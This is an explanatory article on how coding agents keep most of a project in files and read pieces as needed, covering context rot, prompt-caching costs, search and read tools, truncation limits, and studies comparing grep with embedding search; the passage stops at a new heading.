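# How coding agents use file systems as an extended context window

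## Why agents leave most text outside the context window

A coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to search a codebase, edit files, run tests and report back. Examples include OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI. The model can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, and a software project often contains far more. Coding agents therefore leave most of the text in files and read pieces of it as needed.

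A language model processes text as tokens, each usually a word or part of a word. The context is the sequence of tokens that the model receives in one call, and the context window is the maximum length of that sequence. Anthropic equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. Apart from what the model learned in training, only the context can influence its answer, so the context has to include the user's request, the code being repaired and the error message from the last test run.

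A model only turns one sequence of tokens into another, so it needs a second program, the harness, to open files and take other actions. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the harness as the software layer that turns a "stateless" model into a working agent by surrounding it with tools, memory, permission boundaries and feedback. Stateless means that nothing carries over from one call to the next. When a task needs an action, the model outputs a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and its arguments, such as a shell command that prints a file. The harness runs the command and returns the output as text, which is called the tool result. A trajectory is the full sequence of model outputs, tool calls and tool results in one run.

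### The agent loop

Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Context Compaction Theory*, wrote out the loop that connects these parts. They worked mainly from Codex, whose source code is public, and report that Claude Code, Gemini CLI and most other popular agents share the same core design. In plain words, it runs like this:

1. The harness starts with a system prompt (a fixed block of instructions about the model's role and rules) and a description of each available tool.
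2. It waits for a message from the user and adds it to the accumulated text.
3. It checks whether the accumulated text fits in the context window. If not, it shortens the text, a step known as compaction.
4. It sends everything to the model, which returns a response and, often, one or more tool calls.
5. It adds the response to the accumulated text.
6. If there are tool calls, it runs them, adds the results and goes back to step 3.
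7. If there are none, it shows the response to the user and goes back to step 2.

Tirmazi and colleagues trace a short Codex session in which a user asks for a fix to a type error in main.py. The first call contains the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the request. The model returns a shell command that prints main.py, and the harness runs it and appends the whole file to the context. On the second call, the model locates the error on line 42 and returns a patch, which the harness applies before appending a confirmation. The third call produces a command that runs the test suite, and the long test output pushes the accumulated text past the point at which Codex compacts it.

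So three calls were enough to cause problems, and a single user message can trigger dozens. The harness has plenty of room on disk, and many agents keep a full transcript there. Only the model's input is tightly limited, and the harness has to rebuild it for every call.

*Context Engineering for AI Agents* (Ji, 2025), an account of building the general-purpose agent Manus, gives three reasons for not putting everything in the context window. Tool results can be large enough to overrun the window. Models tend to perform worse as the context grows, even when the window has room. Long inputs also cost money on every call.

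### The hard limit

Breunig (2026) recalls in *The State of Context Engineering* that by the end of 2024, context windows had grown from about 128,000 tokens in models such as GPT-4o to a million in Google's Gemini 1.5, and many developers expected to put everything in the window instead of choosing what to include. Meta's Llama 4 Scout then came with a window of 10 million tokens, but it was hard to run and never caught on. A million tokens has since become a normal size for a leading model. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) lists a window of 1 million tokens, with at most 128,000 tokens of output.

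A million-token context window is still small next to a big codebase. Google's publicity for Gemini 1.5, which Breunig reproduces, equated a million tokens with over 30,000 lines of code. Many small projects would fit, but a large company's code can run to millions of lines. The agent's own work adds more text, since logs, test output and web pages all arrive as tool results.

### Context rot

Even when a project fits in the context window, loading all of it can be a mistake, because models often become less accurate as their context grows, well before they reach the window's limit. This is called context rot. Willison (2025) credits the phrase to a Hacker News commenter, who wrote in June 2025 that Gemini 2.5's output got worse at around 100,000 tokens, and faster if the context held many distractions and dead ends. A month later, Chroma used the phrase as the title of a technical report,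 *Context Rot* (2025), which later papers cite for the term. Chroma sells search infrastructure for AI applications, so it has an interest in the finding, though it also released its code.

Chroma tested 18 models. Its most realistic experiment used 306 questions about a long chat history between a user and an assistant. Each model answered every question once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens on average, and once with only the relevant passages, about 300 tokens. Every model family did better on the short version. One question was how many days had passed between a gardening workshop and the planting of tomato saplings. Given the full history, Claude Sonnet 4 wrongly answered that the dates weren't there. Extra reasoning before the answer raised scores on both versions but didn't close the gap.

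The models in that test are now old, but newer models still showed the effect through at least mid-2026. It depends heavily on the task. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models at 32,000 and 128,000 tokens and found that accuracy fell by a median of 10.4 percentage points at the longer length. Much of the loss came from invented answers. When given more text, most models more often supplied details about things the documents never mentioned.

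*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and measured separately how well they find facts and how well they keep track of changes. The commercial models were close to perfect at finding facts even at 512,000 tokens, but tracking changes went much worse. In one task, which is close to a coding agent's daily work, the model receives the initial contents of some files, followed by a long series of edits, and has to reproduce a few lines as they stand at the end. Across the benchmark, which also includes prediction tasks, performance fell by as much as 80% between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens. On three simpler puzzles, such as following balls under cups as the cups change places, leading models at 512,000 tokens often did no better than a naive guess.

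These results don't apply directly to coding agents, because Yen and colleagues told the models not to solve the tracking tasks with code. They wanted to measure what a model can do from its context alone. After 200 edits to a file, a coding agent can print the file and do one short read instead of reconstructing its contents from the edits. That is a good argument for keeping the current state of a project on disk.

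Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* attributes context rot to the transformer architecture and to training data. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, every token can draw on every other, so n tokens have n² pairwise relationships, and the model becomes less able to represent them as n grows. Training data also contains more short sequences than long ones. On this account, each added token uses up a little of an "attention budget", regardless of its content.

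Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, disputes the "whatever the token says" part. A transformer divides a fixed amount of attention among the tokens in its context. If the relevant passage has the score s, and every other token j has the score sⱼ, the passage receives the share

a = exp(s) / (exp(s) + Σ exp(sⱼ))

In an invented example, the passage scores 6 and 10,000 unrelated tokens score −4 each, so the passage keeps about 69% of the attention. If four tokens that also score 6 replace the 10,000 unrelated ones, the passage's share drops to 20%.

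Liu hid a statement such as "the secret code of the river is 4821" in filler text and asked models for the code. With neutral filler, a model of 1.5 billion parameters stayed at least 96% accurate up to 32,000 tokens. With filler made of similar statements, some of which gave the river a different code, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. The contradictory statements caused most of the drop. Across about 126,000 trials on five models, the share of attention left on the right statement explained 35% to 58% of the variation in the loss of accuracy, depending on the model, while length explained at most 8%.

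These were small models, the main task was artificial, and Liu measured attention without manipulating it, so the result is a correlation. Liu also found that length alone hurt in one case, when padding with blank space lowered scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Still, Chroma's results also point to distraction. Adding one sentence that resembled the right answer but wasn't it lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further.

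If Liu is right, coding agents are at a disadvantage because their contexts fill up with near-copies, such as a function before and after an edit, three runs of the same test with different errors, or two conflicting configuration files. An agent that reads only the current version of the relevant function adds fewer near-copies to its context. None of these studies covers the very latest models, so how much this problem still affects them is an open question.

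### Cost and prompt caching

The third reason is that text in the context window costs money. Providers charge by the token, and since the model keeps nothing between calls, the harness sends the same text again with each call. Ji reports that the model in Manus reads about 100 tokens for every one it writes.

The total follows from the loop. Say a run takes n calls. Let P be the number of tokens in the fixed prompt (the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's message), and let oᵢ be the number of tokens that the harness adds after call i, meaning the model's response plus any tool results. The prompt goes out n times. Whatever arrives after call i goes out with each of the n − i calls that follow. If the harness never removes anything, the total input is

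n·P + Σ oᵢ·(n − i)

with i running from 1 to n.

If an agent reads a 10,000-token file after call 5 of a 50-call run, which is about the average length of a Manus task, the harness sends that file 45 more times, whether or not the agent still needs it after call 6. That adds 450,000 input tokens. At the $8 per million input tokens that Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists, reading the file once costs $3.60.

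The total number of input tokens also grows faster than the number of calls. With a prompt of 10,000 tokens and 2,000 new tokens after every call, a run of 50 calls uses 2.95 million input tokens, although the context never exceeds 108,000 tokens. A run of 100 calls uses 10.9 million, nearly four times as many.

Those figures are without prompt caching, but nearly everyone who runs agents at scale will want to use it. For each token in the context, the model computes intermediate values that depend only on that token and the ones before it. A provider can store these values and reuse them when the next call begins with exactly the same tokens, charging much less for that part. This suits the agent loop well because each call normally repeats the previous context and adds something at the end.

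The discount for cached input has grown. In July 2025, by Ji's figures, cached input for Claude Sonnet cost a tenth of the normal price. For Claude Fable 5.2 it costs $0.20 per million tokens, a fortieth of the normal price. Storing the values in the cache costs extra, though. On Anthropic's price list for Claude Mythos 5.1, a limited-release model, plain input costs $10 per million tokens, writing to a five-minute cache costs $12.50 and reading from the cache costs $0.25. At those prices, sending the 10,000-token file 45 times costs $4.50 without caching and about 24 cents with it.

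The saving depends on the beginning of the context staying exactly the same. If one token changes, the stored values for every token after it can't be reused, because those values depend on it. Ji gives the example of a system prompt that opens with the time to the second, which changes on every call, so the provider can never reuse what follows. Adding or removing a tool halfway through a run has a similar effect, because tool descriptions usually sit near the beginning.

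Loading files freely and deleting them later can therefore be expensive. For example, an agent might have a 200,000-token context with a 10,000-token file near the start that it no longer needs. Deleting the file invalidates the cache for everything after it, so the next call has to write about 190,000 tokens to the cache again. At the Mythos 5.1 prices, that call costs about $2.38 instead of 5 cents. Each later call saves a quarter of a cent, so the deletion pays for itself after more than 900 calls.

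Because cached tokens cost a fortieth of the price of uncached ones, caching greatly weakens the cost argument against long contexts. But it also makes keeping bulky text out from the start cheaper than removing it later. Caching doesn't solve the other two problems, because cached tokens take up as much of the window as any others and compete for attention just the same.

### A path in place of the text

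A file path such as src/billing/invoice.py takes perhaps ten tokens. Sending the path 45 times uses about 450 tokens, while sending a 10,000-token file 45 times uses 450,000. In the approach Anthropic calls "just in time" loading, the agent keeps lightweight references, such as file paths, saved queries and web links, and uses tools to fetch the contents when it needs them. With a large data file, it can run a query, save the result and print only the first or last few lines.

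An agent can often tell from files' names, folders, sizes and dates which ones to open and which to skip. For example, a file called test_utils.py in a folder of tests probably has a different purpose from a file of the same name among the core code. When these details aren't enough, the agent can search for exact strings or by similarity of meaning.

Anthropic acknowledges that exploring files during a task is slower than having the right text ready in advance, and that an agent with poor tools or poor guidance can fill its context with dead ends. Each extra search or file read also requires another call to the model, which sends the whole context again.

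An agent that leaves text in files doesn't have to decide early what will matter. Ji objects to permanently cutting down a context because nobody can reliably predict which tool result will be critical ten steps later. Manus drops a document's text from the context as long as it keeps the path, and a web page's text as long as it keeps the address. If the agent needs the document at step 40, it can read it again.

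## How an agent finds and reads part of a file

A path is only useful if the agent can work out which file and which lines it needs. To find them, it cycles through listing a directory, searching for a string, opening some lines around a match, following a name from there into another file, and running a test. After each result, the model decides whether to read more or start editing. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (2026), an article by the software consultancy Thoughtworks, calls file reading and searching the most basic and powerful way for a coding agent to get more context.

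### A worked example

Suppose a repository has 600,000 lines of code at about 10 tokens a line. That is about 6 million tokens, six times the capacity of a 1-million-token context window. A user reports that the program sometimes stops with the error "negative tax amount" and asks for a fix.

| Step | What the model sends | What returns | Tokens |
| :--- | :--- | :--- | ---: |
| List a directory | `ls src/billing` | About 60 names of files and folders | 400 |
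| Search for a string | `rg -n "negative tax amount" src` | 8 matching lines, with paths and line numbers | 300 |
| Read around one match | `sed -n '210,329p' src/billing/invoice.py` | 120 lines | 1,200 |
| Read around another | `sed -n '31,150p' src/billing/refund.py` | 120 lines | 1,200 |
| Follow a reference | `rg -n "round_tax" src` | 5 matching lines, one of them the definition | 200 |
| Read the definition | `sed -n '40,119p' src/shared/money.py` | 80 lines | 800 |

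The program `rg` (ripgrep) does exact search, which finds a literal string or a pattern. The `sed` commands print a range of lines. One match was at line 270 of `invoice.py`, so the agent opened about 60 lines on either side. Those lines showed that the tax comes from the function `round_tax`, which led to the next search. Altogether the agent read 4,100 tokens, or about 0.07% of the repository.

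Next the agent might run `pytest tests/billing/test_invoice.py`, which returns a few lines if the tests pass. If a test fails, the output includes the failed check and the code that led to it, perhaps 500 tokens, and may show whether money.py is the file to fix. If it doesn't, the agent goes back to searching.

The model sends each command in a tool call. In the format that OpenAI's *Codex Prompting Guide* recommends, the call can also specify the folder to run the command in and a time limit. Each call takes the model a few dozen tokens to write.

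The agent adds those 4,100 tokens to its context, but the harness sends far more, because every call repeats everything before it. Suppose the fixed prompt is 10,000 tokens and the agent takes one step per call. By the time it makes its edit, on the seventh call, the harness has sent 83,500 input tokens, ignoring the model's own output and the test. The fixed prompt, sent seven times, accounts for 70,000 of them. A sample log in OpenAI's *Non-interactive mode* has similar proportions. Codex lists one directory and names the three folders in it, using 24,763 input tokens, 24,448 of them cached, and 122 output tokens. The log is a documentation sample, not a measurement, but the listing can account for only a small part of that input.

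So an agent can save more tokens by making fewer calls than by trimming a few lines from each read. In Codex's standard prompt, OpenAI tells the model to decide which files it will need before it calls any tool, to request them together, and to read files one at a time only when it can't know the next file without seeing a result. In the example, the listing and the first search can share a call, and so can the two 120-line reads. That leaves five calls and 61,200 input tokens. The search for round_tax has to wait, since the agent doesn't know the name until it has read invoice.py. Batching can also waste tokens, because an agent will sometimes guess wrong about which files it needs and carry the unwanted text in its context for the rest of the run.

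### What an agent learns before it opens a file

The listing in the example took up a third as much context as one 120-line read, and it covered about 60 files and folders. Anthropic points out that an agent can use names to guess a file's purpose, sizes to guess its complexity and timestamps to guess its relevance. A folder called `billing` is a reasonable place to look for a tax bug. An agent should search a 9,000-line file first, then read it in pieces. If the bug appeared yesterday, a file changed yesterday is a likely place to find it.

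A plain `ls` gives the agent only file names, while `ls -l` adds sizes and dates, and `wc -l` counts lines. Claude Code's Glob tool finds files by a name pattern such as `src/**/*.ts`, which matches every TypeScript file under `src`. Glob sorts its results by modification time and, according to Anthropic, stops at 100 files and flags that the list was cut off so that the model can narrow the pattern. Anthropic's *Tools reference* says that Claude Code's read and search tools don't need the user's permission inside the project folder, so the agent can look around without interrupting the user.

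These clues can also mislead. Git doesn't store modification times, so nearly every file in a freshly downloaded repository has the same date, and an agent that starts each task from a new copy learns almost nothing from timestamps. A file named `utils.py` could contain anything. A folder of generated code may contain a near-copy of the file the agent should edit. The Thoughtworks article suggests that developers consider how well their existing code serves as context. Clear names are probably the easiest improvement, because the agent reads them before it has done much else.

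An agent that goes from names to searches to lines is loading context "just in time". The alternative is to choose the relevant passages before the model starts, often by similarity of meaning, and put them into the first call. An agent that searches for itself can use each result to decide where to look next, and it reads the files as they are now. An index from last week may still describe a function that someone has since deleted. Claude Code combines the two approaches by loading the project's instruction file, CLAUDE.md, at the start and leaving the agent to find everything else. Anthropic suggests that a mixed approach may suit material that changes less often, such as legal or financial documents.

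This lets the model choose what to read. *Context Engineering for Coding Agents* calls that a prerequisite for running agents without supervision, but warns that nobody can be sure the model will load a given piece of text when it should.

### Choosing a range and following references

Claude Code's Grep tool, a wrapper around ripgrep, can return only the paths of matching files (the default), the matching lines with their line numbers, or a count of matches per file. A count is useful for a common word, because the agent can learn that a full search would return, say, 4,000 lines without having to read them.

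How many lines to open around a match is a judgment call. LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, sets a default of 100 lines in its file-reading tool. Its *READ FILE TOOL DESCRIPTION* advises the model to scan the first 100 lines of a large file for the structure, then page through further sections, and to read a whole file only when an edit requires it.

If the range is too narrow, the agent has to make another call, which in the constructed example means resending about 14,000 tokens. If the range is 80 lines too wide, every later call includes 800 unneeded tokens, or 16,000 over 20 calls. The two mistakes cost about the same here, before any discount for caching. The extra call also takes time, and the extra lines add to the text that competes for the model's attention.

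An exact search for a reference such as `round_tax` also matches comments, old documentation and any unrelated function with the same name, and the model has to tell these apart. A language server, the program that gives code editors features such as "go to definition", uses the structure of the code instead. Claude Code can use one to jump to a symbol's definition, list every reference to it or trace which functions call it. It also receives type errors automatically after each edit. However, the user must first install a plugin for the language, and the feature doesn't work in cloud sessions. Most agents don't use a language server. *Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compares the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and reports that eight provide general search programs such as grep, find and ripgrep and rely on the model to interpret the results.

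The model also mostly decides when to stop reading. OpenAI instructs Codex to read enough context before changing a file, and to stop and report to the user if it is rereading the same files without clear progress. Claude Code's Edit tool adds a mechanical check. It replaces one string with another, and the edit fails if the old string doesn't exactly match text in the file, or if it occurs more than once and the model hasn't asked to replace every copy. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 must also have read the file earlier in the conversation. Newer models can edit a file they haven't read if reading it wouldn't require the user's permission.

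Requiring an exact match protects against a common problem, in which a colleague changes a line after the agent has read it. The old string no longer matches, so the agent has to look again. The requirement doesn't prevent a correct edit in the wrong place, such as a fix to invoice.py when the fault is in money.py.

### Special tools or a plain shell

The example used ordinary shell commands, but harness developers have long disagreed about whether a model needs its own tools. SWE-agent, a 2024 research system, was an influential case for special tools. Its developers argued that a model, like a person, needs an interface that suits it, and they gave it custom commands for moving around a repository. Its file viewer showed a window of lines that the model could scroll or move to a specific line, so the model no longer needed to print a long file to read part of it. Ordinary shell commands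 such as `cat` still worked. Rombaut credits SWE-agent with showing that the design of such commands affects how well an agent performs.

The same project later produced mini-SWE-agent, which has no file viewer. Its only tool runs a shell command, so the model reads with programs like `sed`, searches with `grep` and edits with any available command. Each command runs in a fresh process. The harness doesn't shorten the history, and the agent crashes if the context outgrows the window.

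Designs between these two vary a lot, but less in what the model can do than in how many tools it has. The 13 agents in Rombaut's comparison give the model from 0 to 37 tools, but wherever the model directs the work, it can read, search, edit and execute. Moatless Tools, which has a large set, includes separate tools for finding a class, a function and a code snippet, while an agent with only a shell does all three with one search program.

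Training also affects how well a model uses a particular tool. OpenAI says that it trained its Codex model mainly with a terminal tool, and that specialized tools work best when their names, arguments and output stay close to those of the underlying command, such as a directory-listing tool that resembles `ls`. OpenAI found that the model stopped running git in the terminal altogether when it had a dedicated git tool and an instruction to use it. Other kinds of tools, such as semantic search, also work but need more tuning.

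Claude Code has partly switched from special tools to shell commands. On macOS and Linux, Anthropic now leaves Glob and Grep out of the default set, and Claude searches with `find` and `grep`, which run faster substitutes that come with Claude Code. On Windows, Glob and Grep remain the default. Claude still reads files with a special tool, Read, which takes a path and, optionally, a starting line and a number of lines. Read adds line numbers and handles images, PDFs and notebooks, which a shell command would return as unreadable bytes or raw markup.

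A shell lets the model combine programs in ways that no tool designer planned for. In one call, the model can count the matches of a search, sort them by folder and print only the top five, using a few dozen tokens. A dedicated file-reading tool gives the harness more control. Each call is identifiable as a file read, so the harness can apply a limit suited to files, check permissions by path and record what the model has seen. Anthropic has tried to keep both advantages in Claude Code, which also counts it as reading a file when Claude views a single file with a simple command such as `cat`, `head` or `sed -n`.

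### Limits that can hide text

Even a careful agent's command sometimes prints far more than expected, so harnesses cap how much a single tool call can return. Anthropic and OpenAI document the limits below. The line counts assume 10 tokens per line and four characters per token. The Codex row gives OpenAI's advice to developers who build their own harness around its Codex models.

| Tool | Limit on one result | Lines of code, roughly | What the model gets beyond the limit |
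| :--- | :--- | ---: | :--- |
| Claude Code, reading a whole file | 25,000 tokens | 2,500 | The first page and a notice |
| Claude Code, successful command | About 30,000 characters | 750 | A path to the saved output and a short preview |
| Claude Code, failed command | About 10,000 characters | 250 | The beginning and end, with no path |
| Codex models, any tool | 10,000 tokens | 1,000 | The beginning and end, with a marker between them |

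Claude Code also does not read a whole file over 256 KB (roughly 6,500 lines), and instead returns an error with instructions to request a portion or search. Since version 2.1.296, Claude can override both limits when it needs an entire file, up to the space left in the context window. Codex users can change how much of each tool output the harness stores, using a setting shown in OpenAI's *Sample Configuration*.

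Keeping the beginning and end makes sense for many commands, since a build log often opens with its settings and closes with a summary. But if a test run prints 3,000 lines and the useful error message is at line 1,400, OpenAI's rule gives the model only the first 500 lines and the last 500. The summary may show which test failed, but the message explaining why is in the 2,000 lines that the harness removed.

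*Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes the developer Mario Zechner, who found that Codex used to limit every tool output to 256 lines or 10 KB and show the model only the first and last 128 lines. Zechner thought this explained why the model went in circles. Kellogg believed that OpenAI had no fast way to count tokens exactly inside Codex, so it chose a limit with plenty of margin. Kellogg also noticed that GPT-5 in Codex read files with commands that printed only about ten lines. The current advice allows about four times as much text and estimates the token count by dividing the number of bytes by four.

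Claude Code limits the output of a failed command to a third of what it allows for a successful one, and doesn't save the rest where the agent can search it. A test suite with a failing test normally ends with an error code, so Claude Code treats it as a failed command and applies the lower limit. Anthropic makes exceptions for programs such as `grep` and `diff`, which use the same code to report that they found no match or that two files differ. An agent that expects long test output can avoid the problem by writing the output to a file and searching that file.

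Truncation does less harm when the model knows about it. OpenAI's marker replaces the missing text and gives the number of tokens removed. *Add model-controlled truncation for code mode results*, a change to Codex, adds the original length at the top of the result and lets the model set the limit. It applies when the model writes a short program that calls several tools, and the default limit is again 10,000 tokens. When Claude Code returns only the first page of a file, it adds a "PARTIAL view" notice with the amount returned and instructions for getting more. Claude Code doesn't count this as reading the file, so a model that must read a file before editing it can't make edits after seeing only the first page.

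A harness can only report truncation that it performs itself. If the model runs `rg "round_tax" | head -20`, `head` outputs only the first 20 lines, and the harness receives what looks like a complete result whether there were 20 matches or 2,000. Similarly, a `sed` range can end three lines before the condition that matters. The model could infer from its commands that something may be missing, but the output doesn't indicate this.

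Searches can also skip files without warning. Ripgrep ignores whatever the project's `.gitignore` file lists, typically generated code, downloaded packages and local settings. Claude Code's Grep tool does the same, but Glob includes those files by default, so an agent can find a file by name with Glob and then fail to find a string in it with Grep. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code versions before 2.1.208 returned "No files found" when ripgrep rejected a search pattern as invalid, even if the text was there. Claude Code now returns ripgrep's error message, so the model can correct the pattern and search again.

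## Exact search, embedding search and separate search agents

An exact search can find nothing, even with a valid pattern and no skipped files, because the code uses different words from the search. In the tax example, the user quoted an error message that appeared in the program. If the user had written "some invoices come out below zero" instead, a search for those words would have missed `invoice.py`. An agent can also search by meaning or by the structure of the code, and some agents hand the whole search to a second model.

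### Three ways to search

Exact search checks the current files for a pattern, so it needs no preparation and is never out of date. A search for `round_tax` finds every line that contains the string, even in a file that a colleague saved a second ago. But the agent has to know or guess the string.

Some studies of code search test BM25, a relative of exact search. It is a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. Rare words count for more, because a word's weight is roughly ln(N/n), where N is the number of documents and n is the number that contain the word. Among 10,000 files, a word that appears in 5 of them has a weight of about 7.6, and a word that appears in 5,000 has a weight of about 0.7. BM25 can therefore handle a long, loosely worded query, but it can't match a query word to a file that doesn't contain it.

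Embedding search can. A program first splits the files into chunks, such as single functions or blocks of 1,000 characters. An encoder, which is a small neural network, turns each chunk into a vector (a long list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The vectors form an index. When a query arrives, the encoder turns it into a vector q as well, and the program ranks every chunk vector c by a measure such as cosine similarity:

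similarity = (q · c) / (|q| |c|)

The value is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and near 0 when they have little in common. Tech Dev Notes (2026), which reproduces documentation for the code editor Cursor, gives the example of an agent that asks where the program handles authentication and finds `middleware/session.ts`, which does not contain the word "authentication".

*Deep Agentic Search for Repository-Level Code Question Answering* (Rafiei Oskooei, Ilci and colleagues, 2026) describes how embedding search can fail. A chunk boundary can cut a function in half or separate a class from its methods. In a large repository, many passages have similar wording, so the right one can be hard to find among them. The index also has to be updated when the code changes. This takes little computation, since only changed chunks need new vectors, and embedding all fifteen repositories in the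 study cost less than a dollar. But somebody has to build and monitor the system that detects the changes, and a wrong answer from an outdated index is hard to recognize.

Structural search follows relationships in the program, such as which functions call `round_tax` or which files import `money.py`. Claude Code can do this through language servers. Some research systems build a graph of the whole repository, and *CodeNib* (2026) lists one, RepoNavigator, that trains an agent with a single jump-to-definition tool. Structural search needs an analyzer for each programming language, and it can miss calls that the program sets up only while running.

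### Grep against embeddings on chat histories

*Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared exact and embedding search inside working agents. It used 116 questions from LongMemEval, a benchmark about facts scattered through a user's past chats with an assistant. Each question came with 39 to 66 chat sessions, most of them irrelevant. The agents ran in four harnesses: Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and the team's own Chronos. The study tested five models in ten pairings of model and harness.

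Each pairing answered the questions with grep only and with embedding search only. The search results went either directly into the model's context (inline) or into a file that the agent had to open or search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Harness and model | Grep, inline | Grep, in a file | Embedding, inline | Embedding, in a file |
| :--- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Chronos, Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1 | 80.2 | 83.6 | 81.9 |
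| Chronos, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 83.6 | 83.6 | 76.7 | 81.9 |
| Chronos, GPT-5.4 | 89.7 | 87.1 | 81.9 | 75.0 |
| Chronos, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.4 | 79.3 | 82.8 | 76.7 |
| Chronos, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 86.2 | 85.3 | 62.9 | 72.4 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.7 | 68.1 | 75.0 | 79.3 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55.2 | 37.1 | 44.0 | 32.8 |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 93.1 | 55.2 | 75.9 | 67.2 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9 | 81.0 | 75.0 | 82.8 |
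| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 87.1 | 68.1 | 67.2 | 74.1 |

With inline results, grep won in all ten pairings, by between 1.7 and 23.3 points. With results in files, embedding search won in five, almost entirely because grep got worse. Grep's score fell by 11 points on average, while embedding search's hardly changed. The biggest drop was from 93.1% to 55.2%, for GPT-5.4 using grep in Codex.

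Sen and colleagues think grep did well because the answers were often literal strings, such as dates, counts and stated preferences. Embedding search also finds passages that are on the right topic but don't contain the answer, and these can mislead the model. When the text is in files, the agent has to find the right part, read it and combine it with what it already knows, and it can fail at any of these steps even if the search worked. The study didn't test these explanations. Still, the Codex result is a reason for caution about leaving text in files, which saves context only if the agent then reads the files properly.

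This result doesn't show that grep is better in general, mainly because the agents searched conversations rather than code. Sen and colleagues make no such claim, and they name code as an area where the result might differ. Chronos also started each run with 15 passages from an embedding search, so its grep scores didn't come from grep alone.

The paper's second experiment is hard to reconcile with the first. It varied the number of irrelevant sessions, and one of its settings, the full history with inline results, appears to be the same as in the table. In that setting, embedding search led in five of nine pairings. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 94.0% with grep, up from 76.7% in the first experiment, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. If a score can move by 17 points between two runs of what looks like the same test, the smaller gaps in the table don't mean much.

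### What happens on code

Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Embeddings vs. Grep*, tested search without an agent, using 1,265 descriptions of code changes in ten Python repositories. The task was to rank a repository's files so that the ones the change had edited came first. Which method did better depended on the wording of the query, as in two examples about the web framework Django. For "simplify_regexp doesn't replace trailing groups", which contains the name of a function, BM25 ranked the right file first and embedding search ranked it lower. For "Skipped DB cache deletion when culling offset is zero", which uses ordinary words, embedding search ranked the right file first and BM25 missed it completely.

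Earlier benchmarks had shown embedding search well ahead on code. Xue and colleagues found that much of this lead came from unfair comparisons. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how high the right files ranked in its first ten results. On carefully written issue descriptions, embedding search led BM25, a keyword search method, by 0.121 when both worked on 1,000-character chunks. Chunks suit embedding models, which cut off long inputs, but BM25 works better on whole files. When BM25 searched whole files, the lead shrank to 0.034, too small to distinguish from chance. On the rougher text of pull requests, embedding search kept a lead of 0.06 to 0.13.

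They then had a language model add identifiers, file names and error terms that the code might contain to each query. On the issue descriptions, this raised BM25's score from 0.498 to 0.613, above embedding search's 0.532. BM25 matched or beat embedding search in every group of queries, and the same extra words helped embedding search much less. A coding agent does something similar when it reads "below zero" and searches for `negative`, which probably explains much of why agents do well with grep. The model may have known these popular repositories from its training, though, so the technique could work less well on a company's private code.

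BM25 beat embedding search on about a quarter of the issue descriptions, but nothing that Xue and colleagues tried could predict which ones. Combining the two rankings worked better than choosing between them. In reciprocal rank fusion, a file at position r₁ in one list and r₂ in the other gets the score

1/(60 + r₁) + 1/(60 + r₂)

A file ranked fifth in both lists scores 0.031, while a file ranked first in one and thirtieth in the other scores 0.028. On 539 queries held back for a final test, fusion scored 0.551 and embedding search alone scored 0.533.

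Search quality matters less when an agent runs the searches. On 96 tasks, Xue and colleagues gave the same agent a plain shell with grep, a BM25 index, an embedding index or a program that chose among them. The share of tasks in which the agent edited exactly the right files varied by only about 4 percentage points. When they changed the model instead, the share ranged from 3% to 30% on 30 of the tasks. An agent can search again after a bad result, and a good model usually recovers.

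Embedding search makes a bigger difference for very small models. In *Small Agents with Semantic Search*, Lasbordes, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to find the files that a bug fix would change. One version of each model had only a shell with grep, while the other also had colgrep, an embedding search tool from LightOn, where most of the researchers work. The table shows F1 scores for one model, Qwen3-1.7B, after full training on Python issues. F1 combines precision (the share of returned items that are correct) with recall (the share of correct items that the model returns).

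| What the model had to find | Grep only | With embedding search |
| :--- | ---: | ---: |
| Files | 63.8 | 67.3 |
| Classes | 45.1 | 33.1 |
| Functions | 25.1 | 9.5 |

Embedding search helped the model find the right file, but the grep version was much better at finding the right class or function inside it. Exact matching may be better at telling similar symbols apart. Colgrep can also filter by an exact pattern, but the small models rarely used that option.

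Training narrowed the gap at the file level. On a second benchmark, covering seven other languages, the advantage of embedding search fell from 17.0 points in the untrained model to 3.8 after full training. When the first stage of training used only Python, the grep versions lost 14.9 points on those languages and the embedding versions only 2.1. Searching with grep requires guessing what programmers in each language would write, while an encoder trained on many languages makes some of that guessing unnecessary. The embedding version was also faster, but the timings exclude building the index.

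These models are far smaller than the ones behind commercial coding agents. Cursor's own results come closer to normal use. In *Improving agent with semantic search*, Heule, Jia and Jain compared agents using grep alone with agents using grep and embedding search. Adding embedding search raised accuracy on questions about codebases by 12.5% on average (6.5% to 23.5%, depending on the model). In a trial with real users, code from the agent with embedding search was 0.3% more likely to stay in the codebase, or 2.6% in projects with at least 1,000 files. Cursor trained the encoder and sells the product. The comparison also doesn't show how well embedding search would work without grep.

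GitHub measured an even smaller effect when it gave its Copilot coding agent embedding search. Tasks took 2% less time, and the quality of the work didn't change (*Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search*, 2026).

How a harness presents search results can also matter. *RepoNav* (2026) used the same embedding index as its baseline did and attributes its gains to organizing the retrieved passages by file.

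### Adding structure to what grep finds

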